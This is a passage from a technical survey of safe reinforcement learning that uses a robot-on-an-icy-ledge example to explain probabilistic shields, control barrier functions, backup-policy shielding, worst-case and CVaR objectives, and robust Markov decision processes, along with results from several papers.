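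One test of pre-shields used a small grid world where an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. Shielded agents with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, with a patrolling opponent, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture, while the shielded one soon reached the goal reliably.

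The need for a model is the main obstacle to wider use. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model automatically for their own grid worlds, but for other environments somebody has to write it in a specialised language. The calculation also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems.

### Why a risk threshold can fail over a whole episode

Now suppose the ledge is icy and braking fails 5% of the time, leaving the speed unchanged. A robot moving at speed 1 with one free cell ahead falls if braking fails twice in a row, which has a 0.25% chance of happening. With no free cells ahead, the chance is 5%. Every moving robot now has some chance of falling, so a shield that allows no risk would never let a stationary robot set off. A threshold of 1% lets it move at speed 1 as long as it keeps a free cell ahead.

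The threshold applies to one action at a time, but the owner cares about the whole trip. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that we can recast as three stretches of ice, each with a 10% chance of a fall. The robot can bypass the first two but not the third. The limit for the trip is 20%.

If the robot crosses the first stretch and then acts as safely as possible, its risk of falling is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, so a shield with a 20% threshold allows the crossing. At the second stretch, the same calculation gives 19%, so the shield also allows that crossing. A robot that crosses all three stretches falls on 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of trips. To stay within the limit, the shield has to keep a record of the first crossing and block the second.

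Memory does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the robot arrives at one of two junctions with equal probability, each with a safe turning and one that always ends in a fall, and the limit on the probability of falling is 50%. An agent that takes the fatal turning at only one junction meets the limit, but an agent that takes it at both always falls. When the robot is at one junction, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at the other. Allowing the fatal turning at both junctions therefore lets an unsafe agent through, and blocking it at either one interferes with an agent that met the limit. An ordinary shield can enforce a limit of zero on all agents without interfering with safe ones, but Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state problem in which no shield can do both.

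Their solution is to commit in advance, for instance by allowing the fatal turn only at the first junction. They call a shield saturated if it always enforces the limit and loosening it any further would break that guarantee. To approach a saturated shield in practice, they go through a log of the agent's choices and permit each choice only if the worst agent the shield would then allow still meets the limit.

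The table shows some of their results for agents trained purely for reward. Each shielded entry gives the failure rate, then the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed.

| Problem | Limit | Failure rate without a shield | No risk allowed | Threshold per action | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 20.2% |
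| Power management | 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79.2% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, larger map | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

In the first three problems, the threshold either blocked as much as the shield that allowed no risk or blocked nothing. On the larger map, it led to fewer failures and fewer interventions than the shield built from a log, but nobody could have relied on that beforehand, because the threshold gives no guarantee about the whole episode. The shields built from logs need a complete model and more memory, but they could still check over 1,000 actions per second.

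A simpler way to enforce an episode limit is to divide it among the steps. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, prove that this works if the risks allowed at each step add up to no more than the episode limit. Splitting a 2% limit equally over 100 steps allows each action a risk of only 0.02%, and they note that equal splits are typically too conservative. They prefer to keep a running budget and subtract only each action's immediate risk, because subtracting later risk too would count it twice.

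### Control barrier functions

Most robots have continuous positions and speeds, so there is no finite table to fill in. Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the robot's position that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. For the ledge, h could be the distance to the edge minus a 20 cm margin. The robot's velocity must satisfy

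dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant chosen by the designer. The robot may approach the boundary, but only at a speed proportional to the distance remaining. With α = 0.5 per second, it can approach the edge at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m outside the margin, but at only 0.2 m/s when it is 40 cm away. Even if it always drives at the highest permitted speed, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

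A safety filter makes the smallest change to the proposed velocity v that satisfies the inequality. If v already satisfies it, the filter does nothing. Otherwise, the corrected velocity is

v′ = v + (−αh − ∇h·v) ∇h / |∇h|²

Here ∇h points directly away from the edge, the direction in which h grows fastest. Suppose the robot is 40 cm outside the margin and proposes to move at 0.5 m/s along the ledge and 0.4 m/s towards the edge. The filter reduces the speed towards the edge to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along the ledge unchanged, so the robot still makes progress.

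*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a computer applies this rule at intervals rather than continuously. The robot can then stray slightly past the boundary, by an amount that goes to zero as the interval gets shorter. The proof covers a robot that reaches the commanded velocity instantly. For a robot that needs time to brake, h would have to include the stopping distance, just as the table for the grid needed speed as well as position.

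### CBF-RL and the humanoid without a filter

Yang and colleagues use the filter to train a policy that can later run without it. During training in simulation, the filter corrects unsafe actions, and the agent loses more reward the further its proposed action breaks the inequality and the more the filter has to change it. They wanted to remove the filter afterwards because a humanoid robot's limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position make filtering on the robot difficult.

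They first tested the idea on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

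When tested without the filter, an agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent that had never had one, because it had no need to learn to avoid obstacles while the filter did that for it. The safety reward accounts for most of the improvement in the final policy, since adding the filter during training raised success in tests without it by less than one percentage point, which is within the noise for 1,000 tests. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning. It made a clearer difference to the final policy when the simulated movements were noisy. In tests without a filter, the success rate was then 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the safety reward alone.

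Removing the filter still raised the failure rate of the best policy from 1.0% to 7.3%, which would be far too high for a robot near a ledge.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and transferred them to the real robot without further training. With no filter running, the robot located obstacles with a camera and changed its speed to avoid them, even when the operator's command would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, sensing only the positions and movements of its joints. The stairs included wooden steps 14 cm high, two kinds of outdoor concrete stairs, and indoor steps 30 cm high. On the 30 cm steps, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it used a policy trained without the barrier function. These tests show convincingly that the behaviour transfers to hardware, but they do not give a failure rate.

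### Backup policies for unknown dynamics

A barrier function still requires a formula for how actions affect h. Without a reliable model, a backup policy can be used to check whether an action is safe. The robot may take an action if a trusted controller could still bring it back to safety afterward.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) start with a simple backup controller that is known to keep the system inside a certain region indefinitely. For the ledge, the controller might brake and steer towards the wall, and the region might be the low-speed states in a strip beside the wall. At each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the robot took the agent's action once and then followed the backup controller for a fixed number of steps. If the robot would very probably stay safe and end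 up back in the region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. The robot can therefore operate far outside the region, as long as it can get back.

The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty range with each prediction. The range is wide where there are few data, so the shield restricts the robot more in unfamiliar conditions and less as the robot gathers experience. The method had no constraint violations in simulated control tasks. The dynamics may be unknown, but the guarantee assumes that the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, that disturbances have known bounds, and that the stopping controller and its region are correct from the start.

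RECREG does not need even that, because it also learns the backup policy. The backup policy minimises the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, while a separate task policy maximises reward. When the transition probabilities are known, the safety guarantee applies from the first episode. When the agent has to estimate them, the guarantee applies only after it has tried every action in every state a certain number of times. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, this number is (H/ε)² times the number of states, where H is how many steps ahead the shield looks and ε is the permitted error in risk. With 100 states, H = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 million tries of each action in each state. The agent would have to get most of this experience before the shield was reliable, so it would again have to reach unsafe states to learn how to avoid them.

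The measured results are much better than this bound suggests. Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG reached the required safety level in almost all their small test problems, with exceptions mainly in the larger ones. Competing methods met the requirement less consistently, and often earned less reward when they did.

Learned estimates can also extend shields that look only one step ahead. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give the example of a driver who accelerates towards a green light and then cannot stop when it turns red. Their agent chooses among longer manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, and learns the probability that each will finish safely. The shield makes risky manoeuvres less likely instead of blocking them outright. On a simulated city map, the shielded agent had 87% fewer violations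 during training than an unshielded agent with the same manoeuvres, and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian method. Violations were close to zero when the estimates had been learned beforehand, although this requires data to learn them from.

### Filtering in training, in use, or in both

A designer who has a shield or filter must decide when to switch it on.

| Filter active | Accidents while learning | Main risk in use |
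|---|---|---|
| In use only | Not prevented | The policy keeps proposing actions that the filter blocks |
| In training only | Prevented | The policy depends on a filter that is no longer there |
| In both | Prevented | The policy depends on the filter being correct |

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* measures the dependence directly.

The *Ablation Study*, from 2022, trained agents to dock a simulated spacecraft behind a filter that enforced speed limits, then tested them with and without the filter. In a two-dimensional version of the task, the success rate fell from 92% to 34% when the filter was off. When agents received a small penalty for each intervention during training, it fell less, from 73% to 46%. In three dimensions, penalised agents succeeded about 90% of the time with or without the filter. Whether an agent came to depend on the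 filter varied with the random seed, so one good result is weak evidence that a policy can do without it.

The agents that did best when run without a filter had often been trained without one. They were penalized for actual violations during training and learned from them. This agrees with the strong results for the safety reward alone in CBF-RL. A filter may add little to the final policy when the agent trains in a simulator, where accidents do no real damage, though training with one may be the only acceptable option on a real machine.

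Keeping the filter on in both phases need not reduce reward. Oh and colleagues prove this for a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An agent behind such a filter can do exactly what a safe policy can do, so its best achievable return is the same as that of the best safe policy. In their experiments on a successor to Safety Gym, filtered agents had no violations during training, and their final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered agents.

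The result depends on the filter blocking only unsafe actions. A barrier function with a small α, or a backup controller that works only in a small region, also rules out safe actions and may reduce reward. Even a perfect filter can reduce reward if it is used only after training, because the policy was not trained with its interventions. Oh and colleagues describe policies that keep attempting the same blocked action and oscillate as a result. For this reason, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during training and deployment, so that the policies learn tactics that need fewer interventions.

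The training data have to match this choice. If the agent proposes to accelerate and the filter makes it brake, the next state is the result of braking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the executed action, since otherwise the agent learns that accelerating near the edge is harmless. Oh and colleagues instead treat the filter as part of the environment and train on the proposed action, which is consistent as long as the filter stays on. RECREG learns from both actions by updating the executed action's value as usual and giving the blocked one a value of zero, the lowest possible when rewards are never negative.

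A filter with an error in its model can allow unsafe actions in any phase. Suppose the designer computed the table for the grid assuming that braking always works, but the ledge is icy and braking fails 5% of the time. The table lets the robot enter the last cell at speed 1, so a robot that earns a reward for going there falls on 5% of its visits, while the shield records no unsafe actions. A shield computed for a set of plausible models would be more cautious. Learned filters have a similar problem. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter for systems with many variables, proves a safety result for an ideal filter but states that it does not guarantee the safety of the learned one.

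The robot can also end up in a state with no safe action, perhaps because someone bumped into it. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows the actions with the lowest risk. This makes sense when the risks differ, but at speed 3 with two free cells, the robot will fall whatever it does. Braking twice would reduce its speed at the edge from 3 to 1, but the shield can favor braking only if the specification distinguishes a slow fall from a fast one.

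## Training for the worst random outcome

Limits and shields require someone to specify the danger in advance. A designer can instead leave the reward as it is and judge a policy by its bad episodes rather than its average performance. In the strictest version, the designer considers only the worst episode.

### The worst-outcome criterion

The worst-outcome criterion scores a policy by the lowest return that chance can produce while the agent follows it:

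W(π) = the minimum of G over all episodes with a probability above zero under π.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest W(π). *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) argued for this criterion and warned that relying on expected value can be treacherous.

García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example of two policies. One has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ. The other always returns 310 + 2γ. Ordinary training selects the first policy because its expected return is higher by 1. The worst-outcome criterion selects the second, which lowers the expected return by 1 but raises the worst return by 266.

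Few people would object to that trade, but the choice among the three routes is harder to defend. The ledge and the corridor can both end in a fall, which gives a return of 0, so W is 0 for both and 5 for the detour. The robot therefore always takes the detour and never falls, but it earns 5 per trip instead of the corridor's average of 7.92. It would make the same choice if the corridor failed once in a billion trips, because W doesn't depend on how likely each possible outcome is.

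The advantage of this criterion is that the owner only needs to know whether the ledge's fall probability is zero, not whether it is 2% or 15%. However, testing cannot establish that a probability is exactly zero. If the detour crossed a road where a car had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the robot on each trip, all three routes would have a worst return of 0 and the criterion could not rank them. If the detour were closed, the criterion also could not rank the ledge and the corridor, even though the robot falls five times as often on the ledge.

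### Heger's learning rule

Heger's algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, Q-learning computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. It then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target, so Q(s, a) settles near the average target.

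For the worst outcome, the correct values satisfy a different equation:

Q̂(s, a) = min over possible next states s′ of [r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

Chance determines the next state, so the equation takes the minimum over states. The agent chooses the next action, so it takes the maximum over actions. An agent that does not know which next states are possible can use the ones it has encountered, which gives Heger's rule:

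Q̂(s, a) ← min(Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′))

The agent keeps the lowest target it has ever seen for each action. If all the estimates start too high, they can only fall, and they never drop below the correct values, because no target does. They converge to the correct values if the agent keeps experiencing every possible transition. Heger's version, which *SQT* (2024) prints as pseudo-code, uses costs instead of rewards, so the agent keeps the highest target.

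Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 11 for every route and always takes the route with the highest estimate. One safe trip on each route lowers the estimates to 10, 8 and 5. The robot then uses the ledge until it falls, which takes 20 trips on average, and the ledge's estimate drops permanently to 0. It uses the corridor until it falls there too, after about 100 trips, and takes the detour from then on. The robot falls twice before it learns the policy with the best worst outcome.

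If the corridor failed once in a billion trips, the robot would keep using it for about a billion trips. Someone planning with the true model would reject the corridor immediately, but the learning agent responds only to outcomes it has experienced. The rule also cannot correct a false record. If a faulty sensor once reported a fall on the detour, the estimate for the detour would stay at 0 no matter how many safe trips followed.

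### Gaskett's cliff experiment

Chris Gaskett tested Heger's rule in 2003 on a grid beside a cliff, with random movements and an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate. García and Fernández report that the agent did not reach the goal, and that it was so pessimistic that the rule could do more harm than good.

If a gust of wind can push the agent towards the edge at any step, an unlucky series of gusts can end in a fall from almost anywhere on the grid, so the worst outcome is a fall whatever the agent does. With discounting, a later fall counts for less, so the agent does best by staying as far from the edge as possible, even if the goal is beside the edge.

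Gaskett proposed a compromise that blends the best and worst next actions in the target:

r + γ[(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)]

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. With β = 0.5, the agent was about as pessimistic as under Heger's rule, but it sometimes reached the goal.

The blend varies the agent's own next action, while learning still averages over the random next states, so it is not a midpoint between the average outcome and the worst one. The robot makes only one choice per trip, which leaves no next action to blend. The estimates therefore settle around 9.5, 7.92 and 5 for every value of β, and the robot takes the ledge even at β = 1.

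The opposite happens when a robot with perfectly reliable controls drives along the edge of a cliff. Chance cannot make it fall, so Heger's rule allows the route. Gaskett's rule lowers the value of every position beside the edge, because the worst next action there is to drive off. His rule therefore helps against the agent's own mistakes, such as random exploratory actions. *SQT* introduces Heger's algorithm with the story of an adversary who might take control in the next state. That story fits Gaskett's rule better, since β could be the probability that the adversary takes over.

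### Averaging over the worst episodes

García and Fernández consider the worst-outcome criterion too restrictive in general, because it gives full weight to extremely rare events. Heger also proposed a milder version, which ignores the lowest returns if their total probability is below a chosen level. At a level of 2%, the corridor's falls no longer count, so its worst return is 8 and the robot takes it. At 6%, the ledge's falls don't count either, so the robot takes the ledge. But the ignored returns have no effect on the choice, however low they are. At the 2% level, the robot would still take the corridor if a fall there also destroyed a valuable cargo.

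Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, includes these outcomes. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary expected return, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome. For a route with reward R and fall probability p,

CVaR = R(1 − p/α) if α is greater than p, and 0 otherwise.

The reason is that the worst fraction α contains all the falls, which earn 0, and enough safe trips to make up the rest.

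| Worst fraction considered | Ledge | Corridor | Detour | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5 | 7.92 | 5 | Ledge |
| 50% | 9 | 7.84 | 5 | Ledge |
| 21% | 7.62 | 7.62 | 5 | Ledge or corridor |
| 10% | 5 | 7.2 | 5 | Corridor |
| 5% | 0 | 6.4 | 5 | Corridor |
| 2% | 0 | 4 | 5 | Detour |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 5 | Detour |

The ledge is best when the fraction is above 21%, the corridor between 2.7% and 21%, and the detour below 2.7%. If the corridor failed only once in a billion trips, its CVaR at 1% would be almost exactly 8 and the robot would take it.

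An owner who wants to guarantee a particular failure rate needs a constraint on falls, because the fraction α does not limit it. The robot falls on 1% of its trips at α = 10% and on 5% at α = 25%. CVaR suits someone who cares about how low the return is on bad trips and can say roughly what fraction of trips count as bad.

### Why estimates of the tail are noisy

A useful formula lets an agent train for CVaR without knowing in advance which episodes will be the worst:

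CVaR = max over η of [η − E[max(0, η − G)] / α]

The best η is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction. For the corridor at α = 10%, η is 8. The shortfall is 8 on the 1% of trips that end in a fall, which gives 8 − 0.08/0.1 = 7.2, as in the table. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes and sort them by return.
2. Set η to the return at the boundary of the worst fraction α.
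3. Compute the shortfall η − G for each episode below η.
4. Adjust the policy to make the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to the shortfall.

Only a fraction α of the data affects the policy. Suppose the owner estimates the corridor's CVaR at α = 2% from 100 trips, so only the worst two trips count. The batch has a 37% chance of containing no falls, which gives an estimate of 8. It has a 37% chance of containing exactly one fall, which gives the correct value of 4, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives 0. So in more than a third of batches, the corridor looks much better than the detour, although it is worse.

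Tangri and Calliess prove, under some assumptions, that the variance of these estimates, divided by the squared size of what they estimate, scales as 1/(αN), where α is the fraction of worst outcomes the agent considers and N is the number of episodes. An agent that considers the worst 2% therefore needs ten times as many episodes as one that considers the worst 20% to reach the same relative precision. Their measurements on IcyLake, the small icy grid, show the same pattern.

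A very small fraction can also give a safer route the same score as a riskier one. At α = 1%, the ledge and the corridor both have a CVaR of 0, so training would give a robot that had not yet discovered the detour no reason to move from the ledge to the safer corridor.

### Why step-by-step planning can go wrong

Ordinary planning works backwards. It finds the best action in each later state and uses the resulting values to choose earlier actions. This works for expected return because the average of the later averages is the overall average, but the CVaR of the later CVaRs is not always the overall CVaR.

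Suppose the robot must cross a muddy yard before it reaches the junction where the three routes begin. On 10% of trips it gets stuck in the yard and earns 0. The owner wants the highest average over the worst 25% of all trips. Planning backwards, the robot starts at the junction, where the CVaR at 25% is 8 for the ledge and 7.68 for the corridor, so it chooses the ledge.

That is the wrong choice for the whole trip. If the robot takes the ledge, the worst 25% of trips are made up of the 10% that get stuck in the yard, the 4.5% that end in a fall and 10.5% that earn 10. These trips earn 4.2 on average. If it takes the corridor, 10% get stuck, 0.9% end in a fall and 14.1% earn 8, for an average of 4.51.

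Using 25% again at the junction is a mistake. The trips that got stuck already make up 10 of the worst 25 percentage points, which leaves 15 for the 90% of trips that reach the junction. The correct fraction there is therefore 15/90, or 16.7%, which makes the corridor the better choice. The right fraction at each point depends on what else could have happened on the way, so the robot has to keep track of an extra number as well as its position.

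Some measures of risk avoid this problem. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use the entropic risk measure:

ERM(G) = −(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)]

A larger β (unrelated to Gaskett's β) gives low returns more weight. This measure is dynamically consistent, meaning a plan that is best at the start remains best at each later state, so planning backwards works. García and Fernández note that maximising a closely related quantity is equivalent to planning for a worst-case model of the environment.

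The matching version of Q-learning changes each estimate by a step size times 1 − e^(−βz), where z is the target minus the current estimate. A target below the estimate therefore changes it more than a target equally far above. At β = 1, a target 2 below the estimate lowers it by 6.4 times the step size, and a target 2 above raises it by only 0.86 times the step size.

β is hard to interpret, so Su and colleagues also optimise the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which closely approximates CVaR and has a similar fraction α. EVaR is not dynamically consistent, but it equals the highest value of ERM + log(α)/β over all β. Their algorithm solves the entropic problem for several values of β and keeps the best policy.

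They tested it on another grid with a cliff, where each move goes in the intended direction 91% of the time. At α = 0.2, every return over 48,000 episodes was above 0, and the average was 1.92 out of a possible 2. After about 20,000 samples, the value the algorithm learned matched the result of a linear programme.

At α = 0.6, the average return was only −0.074, which is too low for an optimal policy. EVaR is never higher than the average return, so this policy's EVaR is at most −0.074. The cautious policy's returns were all positive, so its EVaR would be above 0 even at α = 0.6. Either the algorithm had not found the best policy or the reported figures contain an error. The results support the method at α = 0.2 on small problems, but not yet across the range of α.

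### CVaR of return and CVaR of cost

CVaR of return does not distinguish harm from a poor result. A robot whose battery runs out halfway along the corridor earns 0, just as it does when it falls. CVaR of cost, which is the average cost over the highest-cost fraction α of episodes, does separate the two. Designers usually limit it while the agent maximises its expected return.

When each fall has a cost of 1, a CVaR limit adds nothing to an ordinary limit. If the failure rate p is below α, the CVaR of cost is p/α. Limiting the average cost of the costliest 10% of trips to 0.2 therefore allows a failure rate of 2%, and the best policy is again to take the ledge on a quarter of trips. A CVaR limit differs from an ordinary one when some episodes cost much more than others. For the two policies that average 25 unsafe steps, the CVaR at α = 10% is 25 for the steady one and 250 for the one with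 250 unsafe steps in a tenth of its episodes.

*Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) gives an example in which the average cost meets the limit but most episodes exceed it. An agent decides twice whether to move, and each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. With a limit of 1.8 on expected cost, the best policy moves with 90% probability each time. The agent therefore moves twice in 81% of episodes, for a total cost of 2.

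### Worst-case soft actor-critic

Yang's worst-case soft actor-critic limits the CVaR of cost. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. Two extra networks learn the mean and variance of future cost. If costs follow a normal distribution, the CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 0.20 for the costliest 90% of episodes, 0.80 for the costliest half and 1.75 for the costliest 10%. A Lagrange multiplier rises whenever the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit.

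Yang tested the method on a Safety Gym task with one fixed hazard and a limit of 15 unsafe steps. The table shows averages over 300 test episodes, 100 for each of three training runs.

| Method | Average cost | Cost, worst half | Cost, worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC, limit on average cost | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
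| Worst-case SAC, limit on worst 90% | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Worst-case SAC, limit on worst half | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Worst-case SAC, limit on worst 10% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on its average cost met that limit, but its worst episodes had much higher costs than those of the unconstrained agent. Nearly all of its cost came from a tenth of its episodes, and the rest averaged about 0.1 unsafe steps. Only the agent with a limit on the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes kept that average below 15. It also had the lowest return, and some of its episodes still exceeded 15. The exact figures are uncertain because each method had only three training runs.

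The formula can underestimate CVaR because it assumes that costs follow a normal distribution. If the robot falls on 2% of trips, every trip in the costliest 1% includes a fall, so the true CVaR is 1, but the formula gives 0.39. Yang therefore developed a second version, in which one network learns the cost at each percentile and the algorithm averages the highest ones. In a toy game about spies, where the costs formed two separate clusters, this version met a limit on the costliest 10% of episodes and the first version did not.

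Yang also compared the versions on two harder Safety Gym tasks, with an average limit of 25 unsafe steps in the half of episodes that had the most. When a car-like robot had to press buttons, the normal version averaged 63.0 unsafe steps in those episodes and the percentile version averaged 20.1. The percentile version's return was only 0.64, compared with 7.06 for the normal version and 21.36 for unconstrained SAC. In a navigation task, the normal version averaged 38.3 unsafe steps in those episodes, with a return of 19.50, and the percentile version averaged 22.6, with a return of 9.23.

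The shape of the distribution cannot fully explain these differences. The normal version also exceeded the limit when Yang applied it to the average cost, which does not depend on the assumption of normality. It reached 65.0 on the button task and 40.4 in navigation. The percentile version met the limit on both tasks.

### Failure counts on a real robot

In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2022) combined a limit on the CVaR of cost with CPO's small, restricted policy updates. They trained a wheeled Jackal robot in simulation to reach a goal without hitting anything, then tested it in a real room with obstacles. The table shows results from ten episodes per method.

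| Method | Episodes with a collision | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| TRC | 0 of 10 | 12.5 |
| Worst-case SAC, normal version | 0 of 10 | −0.6 |
| CPO | 4 of 10 | 3.2 |

Worst-case SAC avoided collisions but earned no reward for the task. Kim and Oh attribute this to large violations early in training, which drove up the Lagrange multiplier and made the policy too cautious. TRC's results show that limiting the tail does not have to reduce return so much. However, ten episodes are too few to establish a low failure rate, because a robot that crashed in a quarter of its episodes would still get through ten without a collision about one time in 18.

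In simulation, worst-case SAC was not reliably safe either. Kim and Oh limited the CVaR of cost per step to 0.025, over the highest-cost 12.5% of episodes. Worst-case SAC reached 0.167 with the simplest robot and 0.067 with a car-like one, while TRC stayed below the limit in every task. These figures may understate the true CVaR, because Kim and Oh calculated them with the same normal-distribution formula.

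Kim and Oh also tested two methods that estimate CVaR directly from sampled episodes. The number of violations fluctuated widely during training, and the agents' scores hardly improved. They suggest that noise in the CVaR estimates made training unstable.

Tangri and Calliess's 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. In theory, keeping the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes (the CVaR) within the limit guarantees that at most 2% of episodes exceed it. CPPO, which adds a Lagrange multiplier on CVaR to PPO, exceeded the limit in 4.8% of episodes with the battery-powered walking robot, 4.5% in navigation and 35.4% on IcyLake, where it did worse than PPO with no constraint. CVaR-CPO, which learns the distribution of costs, came closer to 2%, but none of its 30 training runs with the walking robot met the target, and only 16 of 30 did on IcyLake. A policy that satisfied the CVaR limit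 would also have met the 2% target, so training failed to enforce the CVaR limit in the runs that missed the target.

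## Training for the worst plausible model of the environment

The CVaR figures for the three routes assume that the robot falls from the ledge on exactly 5% of trips. If the true rate is 15%, the worst tenth of trips are all falls, and the ledge's CVaR is 0 instead of 5. A designer who doubts the estimate can train the robot to do well under the worst model consistent with the evidence.

### The robust Markov decision process

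A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model P with an uncertainty set U of models. Writing R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under model P, the problem is to

maximise over π the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in U.

It helps to imagine an opponent who knows the policy and picks the model in U that gives it the lowest average.

Grand-Clément traces the idea back to 1973, but research took off with two papers published in 2005. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, started from the observation that the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities that people often estimate badly. The other paper grew out of a technical report by Iyengar (2002), *Robust dynamic programming*, which gives each state-action pair its own set of possible probabilities, U(s, a). Planning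 can then work backwards as usual, with one extra minimum:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

As an example of one update, suppose that reaching the end of the ledge is worth 10 and falling is worth 0, without discounting. The nominal model gives the ledge a value of 9.5, as before. If the opponent can move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other, it does the most harm by moving 0.1 from the best outcome to the worst. The chance of success then drops to 0.85 and the ledge's value to 8.5.

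Another common set allows 10% of outcomes to be replaced by the worst one, which gives 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.55. The value is slightly higher because some of the replaced outcomes were already falls, so the fall probability rises only to 0.145. This version is easy to learn from experience because the agent needs only the ordinary average and the lowest value.

Each robust update over all states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary planning. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error at least a hundredfold. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003) that, for sets bounded by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra minimum does not increase the worst-case complexity of the update.

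### The ledge still wins

Suppose the uncertainty set is the plausible range of fall probabilities for each of the three routes. The return under the worst model is then 8.5 for the ledge, 0.98 × 8 = 7.84 for the corridor and 5 for the detour. The robot therefore takes the ledge, as it does after ordinary training, and may fall on up to 15% of its trips.

Robust training lowers the failure rate only when failure reduces the return enough. It maximizes the worst-case return, and in this example a fall loses only the reward for one trip. The next table adds a penalty for each fall and shows which route is best.

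| Penalty per fall | Best route under the nominal model | Best route under the worst model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ledge | Ledge |
| 20 | Ledge | Corridor |
| 100 | Corridor | Corridor |
| 200 | Corridor | Detour |
| 300 | Detour | Detour |

Robust training makes the robot switch to safer routes at lower penalties. It leaves the ledge once the penalty passes 5.1, compared with 39.5 under the nominal model, and switches to the detour at 142 instead of 292. A penalty of 20, which had no effect in ordinary training, now cuts the expected failure rate from 5% to 1%.

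Failure can also reduce total reward without an explicit penalty. Suppose a fall destroys the robot, and each future trip counts for 0.99 of the one before. The total reward is then 160 for always taking the ledge, 398 for the corridor and 500 for the detour, so even ordinary training leads to the detour. Many walking benchmarks work this way, because a fall ends an episode in which the agent could have kept earning reward. Fewer falls on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about tasks where a fall reduces total reward only slightly.

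Robust training can even raise the failure rate. Suppose the corridor paid 9.9 instead of 8, so that ordinary training preferred it, but its doors might be locked on up to 20% of trips, which would earn nothing but harm nobody. The corridor's worst-model return would be 9.9 × 0.78 = 7.7. Robust training would then switch the robot to the ledge, which has a higher worst-model return but also a higher failure rate.

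### Choosing the uncertainty set

When people have data, they usually build the set of plausible models from every model within a chosen distance of the estimated one. If the set is a 95% confidence region, the policy's true return will be at least the computed worst-case value with a probability of at least 95%, because the true return cannot be lower than the minimum over the set when the set contains the true model (Grand-Clément).

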